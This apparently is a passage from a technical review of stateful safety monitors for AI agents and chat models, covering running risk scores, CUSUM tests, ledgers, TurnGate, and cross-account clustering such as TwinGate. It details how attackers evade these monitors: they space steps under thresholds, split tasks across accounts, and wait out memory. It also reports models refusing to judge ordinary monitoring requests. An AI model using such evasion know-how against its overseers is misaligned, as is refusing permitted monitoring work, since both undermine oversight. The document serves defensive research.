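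They then added one sentence to each request to say which files, jobs or branches the agent could touch. The products' miss rates on the same actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the products also blocked fewer authorised actions. Tool results became useful once this sentence was added, with a miss rate in the common test of 9% without them and 2% with them. The difference was largest when the agent cancelled a job by its number, where the miss rate fell from 60% to 4%, because only an earlier tool result showed who owned the job.

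The sentences came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct, unlike real users' instructions. Still, their effect suggests that asking the user one question about scope can improve a consent check more than giving the check another thousand lines of transcript.

A stronger model didn't solve the problem either. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's classifier model with Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from ten to one of the 24 actions. This was only because Opus 5.5 refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when it receives no verdict. In a separate set of 224 authorised actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

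Even a correct judgement about consent may not decide the outcome. Codex's reviewer rates both authorisation and risk. When the scope was stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, but still approved 16 of them, usually because the damage looked small or reversible. Anthropic's auto mode has a stricter rule for some dangers. It never approves sending secrets outside the user's systems, even when the user asks, so it doesn't have to judge consent for those actions.

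### What each design catches and misses

| Design | Catches | Misses | Effect of an old flagged passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message alone | Harm that is visible in one step | Split-up tasks, and answers in code words | None |
| Whole transcript, judged as a whole | Split-up tasks, often during preparation | The difference between obeying a planted instruction and ignoring it | Can block every later step |
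| Whole transcript, newest action judged | Split-up tasks and obeyed injections | Effects hidden in the code that a command runs | Little, if a flag blocks only one action |
| User messages and tool calls, newest action judged | Actions that go beyond the user's request | Facts that appear only in tool results, such as who owns a file | None if the passage was in a tool result |

For most agent sessions, the third design is the best basis for blocking a harmful action, and the fourth is a sensible choice for consent. The whole-transcript verdict can still help select sessions for human review. At the benchmark's 10% limit, it would end one harmless session in ten if every flag stopped the work. Sending flagged transcripts to a reviewer instead would let those sessions continue, though the mistaken flags would still take up the reviewer's time.

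## How can a check remember risk without holding it for ever?

A check can account for earlier steps without rereading them by keeping a small record of risk and updating it after each step. If the record fades too quickly, the check misses a harmful task that someone has split across several steps. If it lasts too long, one false flag can block harmless work for the rest of the session, even after the flagged passage has left the transcript.

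A check that keeps a record of earlier suspicion can sometimes catch what it would miss by rereading the session. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent spread a covert task over several code changes. Only a monitor that tracked how suspicion built up caught the task. Monitors that were just shown more of the history missed it.

### Running scores

The smallest record is a single number. Suppose a check gives each step a risk score from 0 to 10 and raises a flag whenever the record is at 8 or above. The record could be the highest score so far, the sum of all scores, or a decaying sum:

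*S*(*t*) = λ*S*(*t* − 1) + score(*t*).

With λ = 0.8, each step keeps 80% of the old total and adds the new score.

| Scores | Highest score | Plain sum | Decaying sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 9, then zeros | Flags at step 1 and every later step | Flags at step 1 and every later step | Flags at step 1, clears at step 2 |
| 2 at every step | Never flags | Flags at step 4 | Flags at step 8 |
| 2 and 0 in turn | Never flags | Flags at step 7 | Never flags |
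| 0.2 at every step | Never flags | Flags at step 40 | Never flags |

The decaying sum handles the first and last rows well. The single 9 falls to 7.2 one step later, and steady scores of 0.2 never add up to more than 0.2/(1 − 0.8) = 1. But an attacker whose steps score 2 can avoid a flag by putting one harmless step after each of them, which keeps the total below 2/(1 − 0.8²), or about 5.6.

A developer can make the sum fade more slowly, but this brings back the faults of the plain sum.

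| λ | Zero-score steps that clear a single 9 | Zero-score steps between 2s that prevent a flag | Steady scores of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | Never flag |
| 0.9 | 2 | 2 | Never flag |
| 0.95 | 3 | 5 | Never flag |
| 0.99 | 12 | 28 | Flag at step 51 |
| 1 (plain sum) | Never clears | No number is enough | Flag at step 40 |

No rate of forgetting removes the conflict. All these rules also have a more basic limit because they use only the scores. If an honest security audit and an attack both score 2 at every step, any rule that flags one will flag the other at the same step.

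Researchers use several of these rules. A detector in *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) flags a conversation if any single turn looks malicious, which is the same as taking the highest score. The defence in *THRD* (2026) uses its evaluation of each reply in the next turn's decision, and *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes a combined score that decays over time.

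Harmless scores add up in practice. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) presents DART, which measures how far each new message moves the agent model's internal state in a risky direction and adds up the movements. Ordinary tool use also affected the total. Subtracting only the average harmless movement gave an AUC of 0.75, and also removing the strongest remaining pattern in harmless sessions raised it to 0.91. DART also limits the harm a high total can do by firing only once. It then adds a reminder about the most suspicious message to the agent's context and lets the agent continue.

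### Adding persistence to the highest score

Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, combines two of these ideas in a formula for filters that match text patterns and don't call a language model. Leaving out two bonuses, for escalating scores and for repeated messages, the formula is

score = highest turn score + 0.45 × (share of turns with a match) + 0.15 × (number of attack types − 1).

The filter blocks a conversation when its score reaches 0.7. Four turns that each score 0.5 for the same type of attack average 0.5, and forty such turns would too, so an average would never catch them. The formula gives the four turns a score of 0.95. Six harmless turns would then lower the score to 0.68 and clear the flag, but a single turn that scores 0.7 blocks the conversation permanently.

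The formula caught 534 of 588 attacks (91%) and flagged 1.2% of about 10,000 harmless conversations. Corll had built nearly all the attacks by assembling known jailbreak phrases into conversations. The formula caught none of the attacks in two other sets, where the attackers used innocent wording. Every score in those sets was zero, so no rule for adding up scores could have caught them.

Accumulation can also add little when single turns are risky enough to be caught on their own. *HRGuard* (2026) combines a limit on each turn, a limit on the running total and a list of hard triggers. In its tests, the running total made almost no difference because the attackers' individual turns already scored far above the per-turn limit.

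Running totals therefore matter most when each step scores low, but above zero. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, formally define this condition as one where no turn reaches the threshold when scored alone, but at least one does when the score takes the history into account. They also found a flaw in an existing test set, CoSafe. Its gradual attacks all had three user turns and the direct attacks in the comparison group all had one, so a monitor could separate the two groups perfectly by counting turns, without recognising any build-up of risk.

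### Sequential tests from statistics

Statisticians have long studied how to decide from evidence that arrives one piece at a time. The sequential probability ratio test, which *Sequential Defense Against Random and Intentional Attacks in Complex Networks* (2015) applies to attacks on networks, compares two explanations for the observations *x*₁, …, *xₜ*:

Λ(*t*) = Σ log [ *P*(*xᵢ* | attack) / *P*(*xᵢ* | harmless) ].

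The test flags an attack when Λ reaches an upper limit, clears the session when Λ reaches a lower one, and otherwise waits for more evidence. Suppose that 60% of steps in attacks use a security tool, compared with 20% in harmless sessions. A step that uses one adds log(0.6/0.2) = 1.10 to Λ, and a step that doesn't adds log(0.4/0.8) = −0.69. For a false-positive rate of about 1% and a miss rate of about 10%, the limits are roughly 4.5 and −2.3. Five steps in a row with a security tool would flag an attack, and four in a row without one would clear the session.

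Clearing a session for good is a mistake when a user can turn to something harmful later. An attacker could behave well for four steps and then begin. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, never reaches a final verdict of "harmless". It subtracts an allowance κ for normal activity at each step and doesn't let the total fall below zero:

*G*(*t*) = max(0, *G*(*t* − 1) + score(*t*) − κ).

With κ = 0.5 and the same threshold of 8, CUSUM flags the steady 2s at step 6 and the alternating 2s at step 15. It never flags the steady 0.2s, and it clears the flag from the single 9 after two zero-score steps. No rule in the first table handles all four sequences as well, but this result depends on κ being between the harmless average of 0.2 and the alternating attacker's average of 1. If the attacker puts three zero-score steps between the 2s, the average falls to 0.5 and the total never rises above 1.5.

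A CUSUM total can also stay high for a long time. If a session continued through 20 steps that each scored 2, the total would reach 30, and clearing the flag would take 45 zero-score steps. A developer who lets sessions continue after a flag could avoid this by capping the total at the threshold.

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses CUSUM to detect users who gradually lead a chat model towards a harmful answer. It estimates risk from the internal activations of a small open model, subtracts the average for harmless conversations, and adds the result to a running total. If the total is high but below the threshold, it simulates the next three turns several times, with attacking messages and with harmless ones. It raises a flag early if the two sets of simulations differ greatly.

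On three test sets, SafeDream flagged attacks an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model complied. It also flagged 6.6% to 8.0% of harmless conversations. The best competing method, which retrains the model, had fewer false positives on all three sets but gave less warning. The conversations were short, averaging about nine turns in one set, so the results are weak evidence for how SafeDream would perform in agent sessions with hundreds of steps.

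CUSUM could also help with recovery, because the last time its total was at zero gives an estimate of when the trouble began. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) describes using this rule to find where an attack starts within a single prompt. The same estimate might show how far back to go in an agent session before continuing, but the paper doesn't test that.

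#### Limiting false flags over a whole session

A small error rate per step can produce a mistaken flag in most long sessions. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) uses a test that limits the risk over a whole period of operation. A number *M* starts at 1, rises after each unsafe event and falls after each safe task. The test revokes the agent's permission to run when *M* reaches 1/α. If α is 1%, the threshold is 100, and the chance of ever revoking permission by mistake is at most 1%, however many tasks the period contains.

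The errors don't have to be independent, which suits agent sessions because errors there tend to cluster. But the guarantee holds only if the chance of an event in harmless use never exceeds a rate chosen in advance. An engineer who loads firmware all day could exceed a rate that suits everyone else. A long harmless stretch also lowers *M*, so the test reacts more slowly to an attack that begins late. Revocation is permanent, so the method limits how often false flags occur but doesn't reduce the harm from each one.

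### Written records

A later check can learn what the suspicion was about from a written record, but not from a score of 6. For the developer who audits a server, the record might read: "Possible goal: attack on an outside machine. Evidence: list of addresses at step 40. Against: the user asked for an audit of their own server." With this record, a later check can see that a request to scan the listed addresses is relevant to the suspicion and a request to update a README is not.

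In rough outline, one monitor in *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment* (2026) reads a session in pieces. It reads each piece together with its summary of everything before, then writes a new summary. For the earlier example of 40 messages with 500 tokens each, a 500-token summary would bring the total reading to about 40,000 tokens, compared with 410,000 for a monitor that rereads everything.

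However, each rewrite can lose a detail that matters later. A mistaken guess about the user's goal can also carry over from one summary to the next and bias how the check reads harmless steps. The record would then cause contamination even though the passage that prompted the guess is gone.

#### Paranoid Monitors

Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, use separate model calls to collect the facts and to judge them. The agent they monitor reads a user's emails to find out how much the user owes friends, then pays them. The first call reads the whole transcript and writes a "ledger" of relevant facts, such as whom the user wanted to pay and whom the agent paid. The second call receives only the ledger and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 5.

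The researchers tested four violations: a payment to a misspelt address, a payment to the wrong person, the use of a forbidden budget, and a large transfer split into small ones. They lengthened the transcripts to more than 50,000 tokens with harmless searches of emails and files. Their main measure was how much higher the bad transcripts scored, on average, than matched harmless ones. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the longest transcripts directly, this gap fell to almost zero. With the ledger, it stayed above 1.5 for most violations.

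Part of that gain probably came from better instructions. The direct monitor was told to look for suspicious behaviour in general, while the ledger's writer was told exactly what to check, such as the recipient of a payment. For three of the four violations, the writer also had to mark the result as a pass or a fail, so the second call had little left to judge. For the fourth, split payments, the writer recorded only a list and a count, and the second call sometimes failed to recognise the pattern as harmful.

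The ledger did solve another problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to judge any split-payment transcript of up to 40,000 tokens, apparently because it mistook the task for a request to help with money laundering. Neutral instructions to extract facts avoided these refusals. But the second call's instructions give the maximum score whenever the ledger contains a refusal, so a mistaken refusal by the first model would count as evidence against the agent.

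Paranoid Monitors writes its ledger once, from a finished transcript, and it never blocks anything. To use the ledger during a session, a developer would have to extend or rebuild it as the agent worked. The experiments didn't cover this.

### Records of what the user has received

A record can also list what the user has already obtained. In the earlier example of a harmful task with three parts, the record would list A and B once the session had supplied them. A check could then block C and allow the README update.

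Suspicion should fade, since it may be wrong and people move on to other work. A list of the pieces a user has been given can last for the whole session, because the user still has them an hour later. Keeping the list causes little contamination, as it affects only requests that would complete a harmful task.

Such a record must depend on what the information can be used for, not on how alarming it sounds. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026) applies this principle to finished conversations, labelling an earlier turn as support for the harm only if the user later reuses, combines or acts on its information. A live check is harder because it runs before anyone can tell what the user will reuse.

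Mishra and colleagues show how a cruder record can fail. One of their signals counts sensitive details, such as names and places, that build up over a conversation. In their tests for leaks of personal information, harmless conversations about historical figures such as Marie Curie could score higher than attacks on fictional people, because the software recognised more of the names.

#### TurnGate

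Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, trained a monitor called TurnGate to find the moment when a conversation has supplied enough. TurnGate keeps no separate record. Before each reply reaches the user, it reads the delivered conversation, the latest question and the draft reply, then passes or blocks the draft. The right turn to block is

*t*\* = min { *t* : Suff(*h*ₜ₋₁, *q*ₜ, *r*ₜ) = 1 },

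where *h* is the delivered conversation, *q* the question and *r* the draft reply. Suff equals 1 if all this information would let a capable person achieve the harmful goal. The draft matters because the same question can lead to harmless general advice or to the missing piece.

The training data came from 16,000 conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity, half of them harmless but full of the same technical terms. Training rewarded TurnGate for blocking at exactly *t*\* and penalised early blocks, missed attacks and blocks in harmless conversations. The table compares TurnGate with other monitors, including the sequential monitor by Chen and colleagues described earlier.

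| Monitor | Harmless conversations blocked | Attacks blocked at the right turn | Attacks blocked too early | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate, 4 billion parameters | 16.6% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |
| Same base model, not trained for the task | 24.7% | 12.4% | 16.8% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with the same view | 17.4% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
| Sequential monitor with GPT-5.2, user's questions only | 35.2% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
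| Qwen3Guard on the conversation | 13.7% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3Guard on a summary | 17.3% | 10.3% | 8.2% | 81.5% |

The second and third monitors had access to the same information as TurnGate and still missed most attacks, so the gain came mainly from training. Giving Qwen3Guard, an open safety classifier, a general summary didn't help, which suggests a written record has to track something specific.

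TurnGate still blocked one harmless conversation in six. The rate would probably be lower for ordinary users, because the researchers chose harmless conversations that resembled attacks. TurnGate also missed more attacks in subjects it hadn't been trained on. A version trained only on chemistry missed 50% of the cybersecurity attacks, compared with 21% for a version trained on cybersecurity.

In a separate test, attackers could see which requests failed and try other approaches. They succeeded in 26% of cases when allowed the fewest attempts and in just under 68% when allowed five times as many. In the main tests, a block ended the conversation, so the results don't show whether TurnGate would allow a harmless request afterwards.

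#### Limits of a list of supplied pieces

In their analysis of decomposition attacks, Sun and colleagues use a more explicit record, a ledger of the pieces of functionality in each answer the service releases. The attack succeeds when the ledger contains every piece the task needs. They worked with a fixed catalogue of tasks and knew which piece each request would supply. A real provider has no complete list of harmful tasks and would have to estimate what each answer adds. An attacker with several accounts can also defeat a ledger kept for one session.

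### Updating the record

The rules below are proposals. The studies above support parts of them, but none tests them together in long agent sessions.

A refused request should not count as something the user has received. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that handles tool calls this way. The monitor computes how a proposed call would change the record, then checks the result against its rules. It saves the change only if it allows the call. Otherwise it leaves the record as it was and sends the agent an explanation of the problem.

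The check should still count refusals separately, or an attacker could keep rewording the request without penalty. If each new wording has a 20% chance of getting past the check and the attempts are independent, at least one of five attempts will succeed 67% of the time. The count should apply only to attempts to get the same piece, so that three refused requests for C make it harder for the next request for C to pass but don't affect the README. Identical automatic retries should count as one attempt, because agents often repeat a failed step without harmful intent.

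When a reviewer overturns a flag, the check should remove the flag's whole effect on the record. With a decaying sum, the check can subtract what remains of the mistaken score. If λ = 0.8, a mistaken 9 from five steps ago still contributes 9 × 0.8⁵, or about 2.9. Subtraction doesn't work for CUSUM, because the total can't fall below zero. Suppose a mistaken 9 raises the total from 0 to 8.5, and ten zero-score steps lower it to 3.5. Subtracting 9 would leave −5.5, which would offset later misuse, when the correct total is 0. The check therefore has to store the individual scores and recalculate the total without the mistaken one. A written summary also has to be regenerated without the mistake, which may have affected how the model interpreted later steps. The correction should cover only the passage the reviewer examined, not everything on the same topic.

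A change of task is harder to handle. Mishra and colleagues use one signal that measures how far a conversation has moved from the user's first stated goal. It can reveal a gradual shift towards harm, but it would also rise when the developer turns from the server audit to the README. What counts as normal may also change, and *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a monitor may then have to rebuild its calibration. For CUSUM, that would mean a new allowance κ for the new kind of work. Resetting the total whenever the task changes would be risky, because an attacker could clear it by announcing a new task.

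A better option may be to keep a separate total for each suspected goal and change it only when a step is relevant to that goal. In the example with alternating scores of 2 and 0, the harmless steps would no longer lower the attacker's total. The decaying sum, which never reached 8 before, would reach it at the eighth relevant step (step 15 of the session). The flag would then apply to further steps towards that goal, and the README update could go ahead. This depends on a model that can identify which steps belong together, and an attacker would try to make each step look like part of a different project.

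## Should safeguards connect evidence across sessions and accounts?

A risk record that covers only one session can miss an attack split across several. If an attacker requests one part of a harmful task on Monday, another in a new conversation on Tuesday and a third from a different account on Wednesday, the provider has three records that each list one harmless piece. The attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign split their work across sessions in much this way.

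The usual fix for contamination is to delete the flagged text or start a new conversation, but this also removes the evidence. An attacker who already has A and B can do the same, and the next check will treat the request for C as an isolated question. To reduce this problem, a provider could let users remove flagged text but keep a short list of the pieces each account has received. An attacker could still use several accounts.

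### A test attack spread over many accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built an attack of this kind to test defences. The attack extends the decomposition experiments that Brown led in 2025 from questions to agents. The supervisor, a fairly weak open model called gpt-oss-120b, is given the harmful goal. It assigns small jobs to GPT-5.2 agents, describes each job as ordinary engineering, and combines the results. Each GPT-5.2 agent starts with a fresh context, and the monitor reads only these agents' transcripts.

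The jobs came from Cybench, a set of security exercises that require recovering a hidden string. On ten hard exercises, the supervisor solved none alone and 37% with ten workers. It solved 40% when it didn't disguise the jobs, so the disguise made little difference. With 20 workers the rate fell to 20%, which suggests that splitting a task too finely makes the attack less effective. A stronger open model, GLM-5, solved 90% alone and gained nothing from disguised workers. The attack therefore helps mainly people whose own model is too weak for the task.

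A monitor that read one transcript at a time caught nearly every attack split up within a single conversation, but only about 20% of those spread across several conversations. It typically stopped the single-conversation attacks while they were still gaining access, whereas the distributed attacks could complete essentially the whole exploit before it reacted.

### Clustering requests from different users

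The defence relies on traces that the parts inherit from their common goal. It handles each new request in five steps:

1. An ordinary monitor reads the request with its own context and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. Another model converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar texts get similar lists.
3. The system compares this embedding, *e*ₜ, with the centre *c*ⱼ of every existing cluster and picks the cluster with the highest similarity, *e*ₜ · *c*ⱼ. If even that similarity is too low, the request starts a new cluster.
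4. The system adds the request and its score to the cluster's stored evidence and drops duplicates.
5. In rare cases, a second language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious items in the cluster, then allows or refuses it. This happens when the request scores high, but not high enough for an outright refusal, or when the cluster has collected enough suspicious items from different sessions.

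Suppose the last rule requires three earlier items that each score at least 0.3 and together exceed 1.2. If three requests from different accounts each score 0.45, their total is 1.35, so the next request in that cluster gets a review. A monitor that judged the requests separately might have allowed all of them.

Clusters also save time. If 30,000 earlier transcripts form 500 clusters, each new request needs 500 comparisons instead of 30,000. The delay was close to the ordinary monitor's for about 99% of requests. The rest took longer, mainly because the second model had to read the evidence.

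Brown and colleagues hid 50 distributed attacks among recorded coding and web-browsing sessions, with either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. They repeated the test with five samples of harmless traffic. A campaign, meaning all the sessions of one attack, counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
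|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One transcript at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | With clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One transcript at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One transcript at a time | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | With clustering | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The paper reports that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. These figures don't clearly show that, because the gap in recall is 6 to 12 percentage points in the lighter traffic and about 11 in the heavier traffic, at different false-positive rates. They do show that when the clustering monitor catches about 85% of campaigns, it wrongly refuses something in more of the harmless conversations in the heavier traffic (4.3%) than in the lighter traffic (roughly 3%).

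The number of people affected grows much faster than that percentage. With 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, a 4.3% rate means about 1,170 harmless conversations include a refusal. A real service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one.

Clustering also led to earlier detection. In the heavier traffic, the 99th percentile of harmful steps before detection was 25.4 with clustering, compared with 37.2 for an ordinary monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. Missed campaigns count at their full length, so some of this improvement reflects clustering's higher recall.

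#### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six people then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, with access to its scores and cluster assignments. One of the two main weaknesses they found was that different names and vocabulary could scatter a single attack across neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. The researchers responded by matching each request to several related clusters.

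The other weakness was larger-scale contamination. Ambiguous items stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused many false positives, potentially for people who had never seen the original text. The final version removes duplicates and shows the second model only the most suspicious items. Neither change makes old items expire, so an item mistakenly given a high score could remain near the top.

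The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt across accounts. In 644 sessions, attackers tried to mislead the second model with fake approvals or fake classifier results, and the defence caught 528 of those sessions (82%). The flagging rate rose as related activity accumulated in other sessions, but within one conversation it stopped rising after the first few thousand tokens.

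### TwinGate's shared memory

Brown's monitor records which session each item came from. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the provider can't rely on any account or session information. It treats all requests to a service as one stream and keeps two embeddings and a verdict for each request.

The first embedding, *s*, captures the literal meaning of a request. The second, *z*, comes from a model that the researchers trained to place the parts of one harmful task close together, even if they share no vocabulary. Training also pushed harmless requests away from these clusters, but didn't pull them towards each other, which could have formed tight clusters too close to the harmful ones. The researchers also included the complete harmful request in the training data to give its parts a common point to move towards.

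For a new request at time *t*, TwinGate first looks for a near-copy among the earlier requests *j*:

max *s*ₜ · *s*ⱼ > τ₁.

If it finds one, it repeats the earlier verdict. Otherwise it compares the second embeddings, and blocks the request if

max *z*ₜ · *z*ⱼ > τ₂.

The first part of a new attack usually passes because the memory contains nothing related to it. When TwinGate caught an attack, its first block came at request 2.65 on average, after the attacker had received one or two answers. Requiring two matches instead of one reduced recall from 77% to 73%, and requiring three reduced it to 51%.

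In the main test, TwinGate blocked at least one part of over 76% of harmful tasks, and it blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. When an attacker adapted its questions, TwinGate reduced the attacker's success rate from 99% to 9%. Rewording every part raised the rate to 16%, and optimising the text against TwinGate's own model raised it to 18%. TwinGate also stored the attackers' failed attempts in its memory, which made their later requests easier to recognise.

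However, 0.2% is a rate per request. If errors are independent, about a third of harmless 200-request sessions would contain a block. The test set also contained no repeated requests. In real use, if TwinGate wrongly blocks a common question, its first rule also blocks the next person who asks almost the same thing. The researchers tried to exploit this by planting altered copies of harmless requests, but the false-positive rate stayed at about 0.2% because the copies were not close enough to the originals. That test doesn't cover ordinary mistakes on popular questions.

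TwinGate's memory also covers only a short period on a busy service. One 40-gigabyte processor holds about 6 million requests, or 100 minutes of traffic at the memory test's rate of 1,000 requests per second. A larger database would cover more time, and TwinGate can merge similar old entries. Merging worked well until the number of entries fell to about 15% of the number of requests. Even if merging cut the entries to a quarter, one processor would cover less than seven hours, so an attacker could wait until the next day to continue.

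### When a group looks like unrelated users

TwinGate's lead author then examined whether any defence of this type can work if attackers use accounts that the provider can't connect. In their study of unlinkable identities, Sun and colleagues generously assume that the defender knows the text and order of all requests so far, and which ones the service can link through accounts, timing or routing. In some tests, the defender also knows which piece of functionality each request supplies.

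The defender still doesn't know who combines the answers. Suppose three new accounts ask for A, B and C. They could belong to an attacker who joins the answers on another computer, or to three strangers with ordinary projects. The service receives the same requests in the same order either way, so a rule based only on those requests can't distinguish the two cases, even with better embeddings or a longer reading of the same text.

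The number of harmless users who want the same pieces determines the cost of stopping the attack. To disrupt a task, the defender needs to block only one essential piece, and the cheapest choice is the piece that the fewest harmless users request. Let *D* be the number of harmless requests for that piece, added up over all tasks, and *B* the average number of these requests that the defender is willing to block. If attackers get one attempt and look just like harmless users, the lowest possible success rate for the attack is

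max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*).

For a single task, suppose 50 harmless users want A, 20 want B and 10 want C. Blocking every request for C stops the attack but wrongly blocks ten harmless users. A defender that can accept only five wrongful blocks could block C in a random half of campaigns, but half of the attacks would then succeed. In the researchers' data, stopping every attack meant refusing 1,998 of 11,393 harmless requests, or 17.5%.

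Stable accounts let a provider stop attacks while refusing far fewer harmless requests. When harmless users returned through recognised accounts and the attacker used new ones, the provider could stop all one-attempt attacks while refusing about 0.8% of harmless requests. Retries removed most of this benefit. With wrongful blocks limited to 1%, attack success rose to 37% after two attempts and 92% after sixteen, because the attacker could keep trying while the provider never learned whether a block was correct.

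Sun and colleagues also tested ten policies, including adapted versions of TwinGate and Brown's monitor. They allowed each policy to refuse at most 1% of harmless requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of unrelated requests. The table shows some results for attackers with one attempt.

| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests for the same pieces refused |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
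| TwinGate | 100% | 0% |
| Brown-style clustering | 100% | 0% |
| Sequential monitor with a running summary | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Perfect list of supplied pieces, for the whole service | 0% | 22.3% |
| Perfect list, plus knowledge of who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

Several scores separated requests that supplied a relevant piece from unrelated traffic, with AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99, but were close to chance at separating an attacker's request from a harmless user's request for the same piece. On task families that the defences had not been trained on, with many such harmless requests, every policy within the limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and 100% on the second.

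Differences in the harmless traffic could explain why these results seem to conflict with the other two studies. Brown's monitor had to separate security attacks from mostly ordinary coding and browsing, and TwinGate's harmless requests came largely from general collections of instructions. In this study, the hardest harmless requests asked for exactly what the attacker needed. The attacks also had only two to six pieces, so they left fewer traces than a campaign of dozens of steps.

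The limit for a provider therefore depends on how many harmless users ask for the same pieces. With only one such request for every attack request, the sequential monitor held attack success to 40% on the first attempt, but it rose to 84% by the fifth. The tasks and harmless requests were synthetic, and nobody has published how often this overlap occurs in real traffic. It is probably large for common programming jobs but may be small for specialised steps in a dangerous project.

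A provider can also look for evidence beyond the text of the requests. Sun and colleagues suggest verified identities, payment records, limits on new accounts and control over where an answer can be used. These measures make it harder to get a new identity or combine the pieces, but they also exclude some legitimate users and cost money to run.

### OpenAI's wider monitoring of risky accounts

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had expanded the context of its monitoring for users it judges to be high-risk, in order to catch cyber abuse. According to the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI expects that someone may combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools into a harmful workflow.

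For higher-risk accounts, Astra refuses most dual-use cybersecurity work (work with both defensive and offensive uses) that OpenAI's standard policy normally allows. Repeated attempts to chain exploits or search for vulnerabilities at scale can lead to further review or restrictions. The announcement doesn't report how much the wider context improves detection, how far back that context goes or how many innocent accounts are rated higher-risk.

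Concentrating on these accounts limits how much data the system reads and keeps most users under the normal rules. But a new account has no history, so this approach works best against attackers who keep using the same account. A false flag can also do more harm if it counts toward the rating, because the stricter rules still apply after the user clears the transcript.

OpenAI has published more about a similar system for conversations about suicide, self-harm and violence. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. In tests that spanned several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe-response performance improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Users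 showed no meaningful preference between ordinary answers with and without the summaries.

The summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistake in a summary can affect a new conversation with the same user. In May, OpenAI said only that it might explore an extension to biology or cybersecurity, so these results aren't a test of the wider monitoring for Astra.

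### Privacy and retained data

A provider can't compare today's request with last week's unless it keeps a record of the earlier one. As of June 2026, Anthropic kept prompts and answers for at least 30 days for its Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5. It didn't offer these models with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider doesn't store prompts and answers. Customers with that arrangement could continue to use older models.

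Anthropic relaxed the rule after businesses objected, as CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported. It now offers eligible customers zero data retention for a limited time. It is also introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which let customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

Local storage removes one objection, since Anthropic no longer has to hold the data, but the data still exists. Software still has to process the requests to find a pattern, and somebody has to decide who can inspect a flagged case. CX Today advises buyers to ask whether "zero retention" also covers logs, metadata and safety signals. Separate storage could make it harder to recognise an attack that uses accounts at several companies, unless the companies share some of their safety signals.

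Storing embeddings instead of text reduces what a reader can see directly. A provider should still treat embeddings as sensitive, because they are useful to a monitor only if they reveal what a request was about. TwinGate acknowledges that indefinite storage would conflict with privacy principles, and it presents merging as a way to limit storage. But shorter retention gives patient attackers an advantage, and none of the studies measures how many real attacks a provider would miss with a limit of, say, one day instead of 30.

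### Customers who share one account

Many people use a model through another company's product, and that company may send all their requests through a single API account. If the provider keeps one risk record for that account, it can mistake harmless requests from several customers for parts of one attack. It may also restrict everyone because of one person.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes how OpenAI responds to suspicious activity on its cybersecurity models. If the activity exceeds a threshold and the customer organisation hasn't supplied separate user identifiers, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access for the whole organisation. If it has supplied them, OpenAI may restrict only the affected user, after human review and warnings. OpenAI can also block individual requests from organisations with zero data retention.

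The identifiers don't have to contain names. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends converting a username or email address into a hash, a fixed code that doesn't display the original. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a service that passes such identifiers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Hashed identifiers let a provider connect a person's requests within one product without learning who the person is.

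However, the provider depends on its customer to assign the identifiers properly. OpenAI permits a session ID for people who aren't logged in, so an attacker could get a new identifier by starting another session. Someone who runs a fake product could invent identifiers for imaginary users. A provider can still keep a separate record for the whole API account, but it should use that record to choose cases for review before it blocks the account and cuts off hundreds of people.

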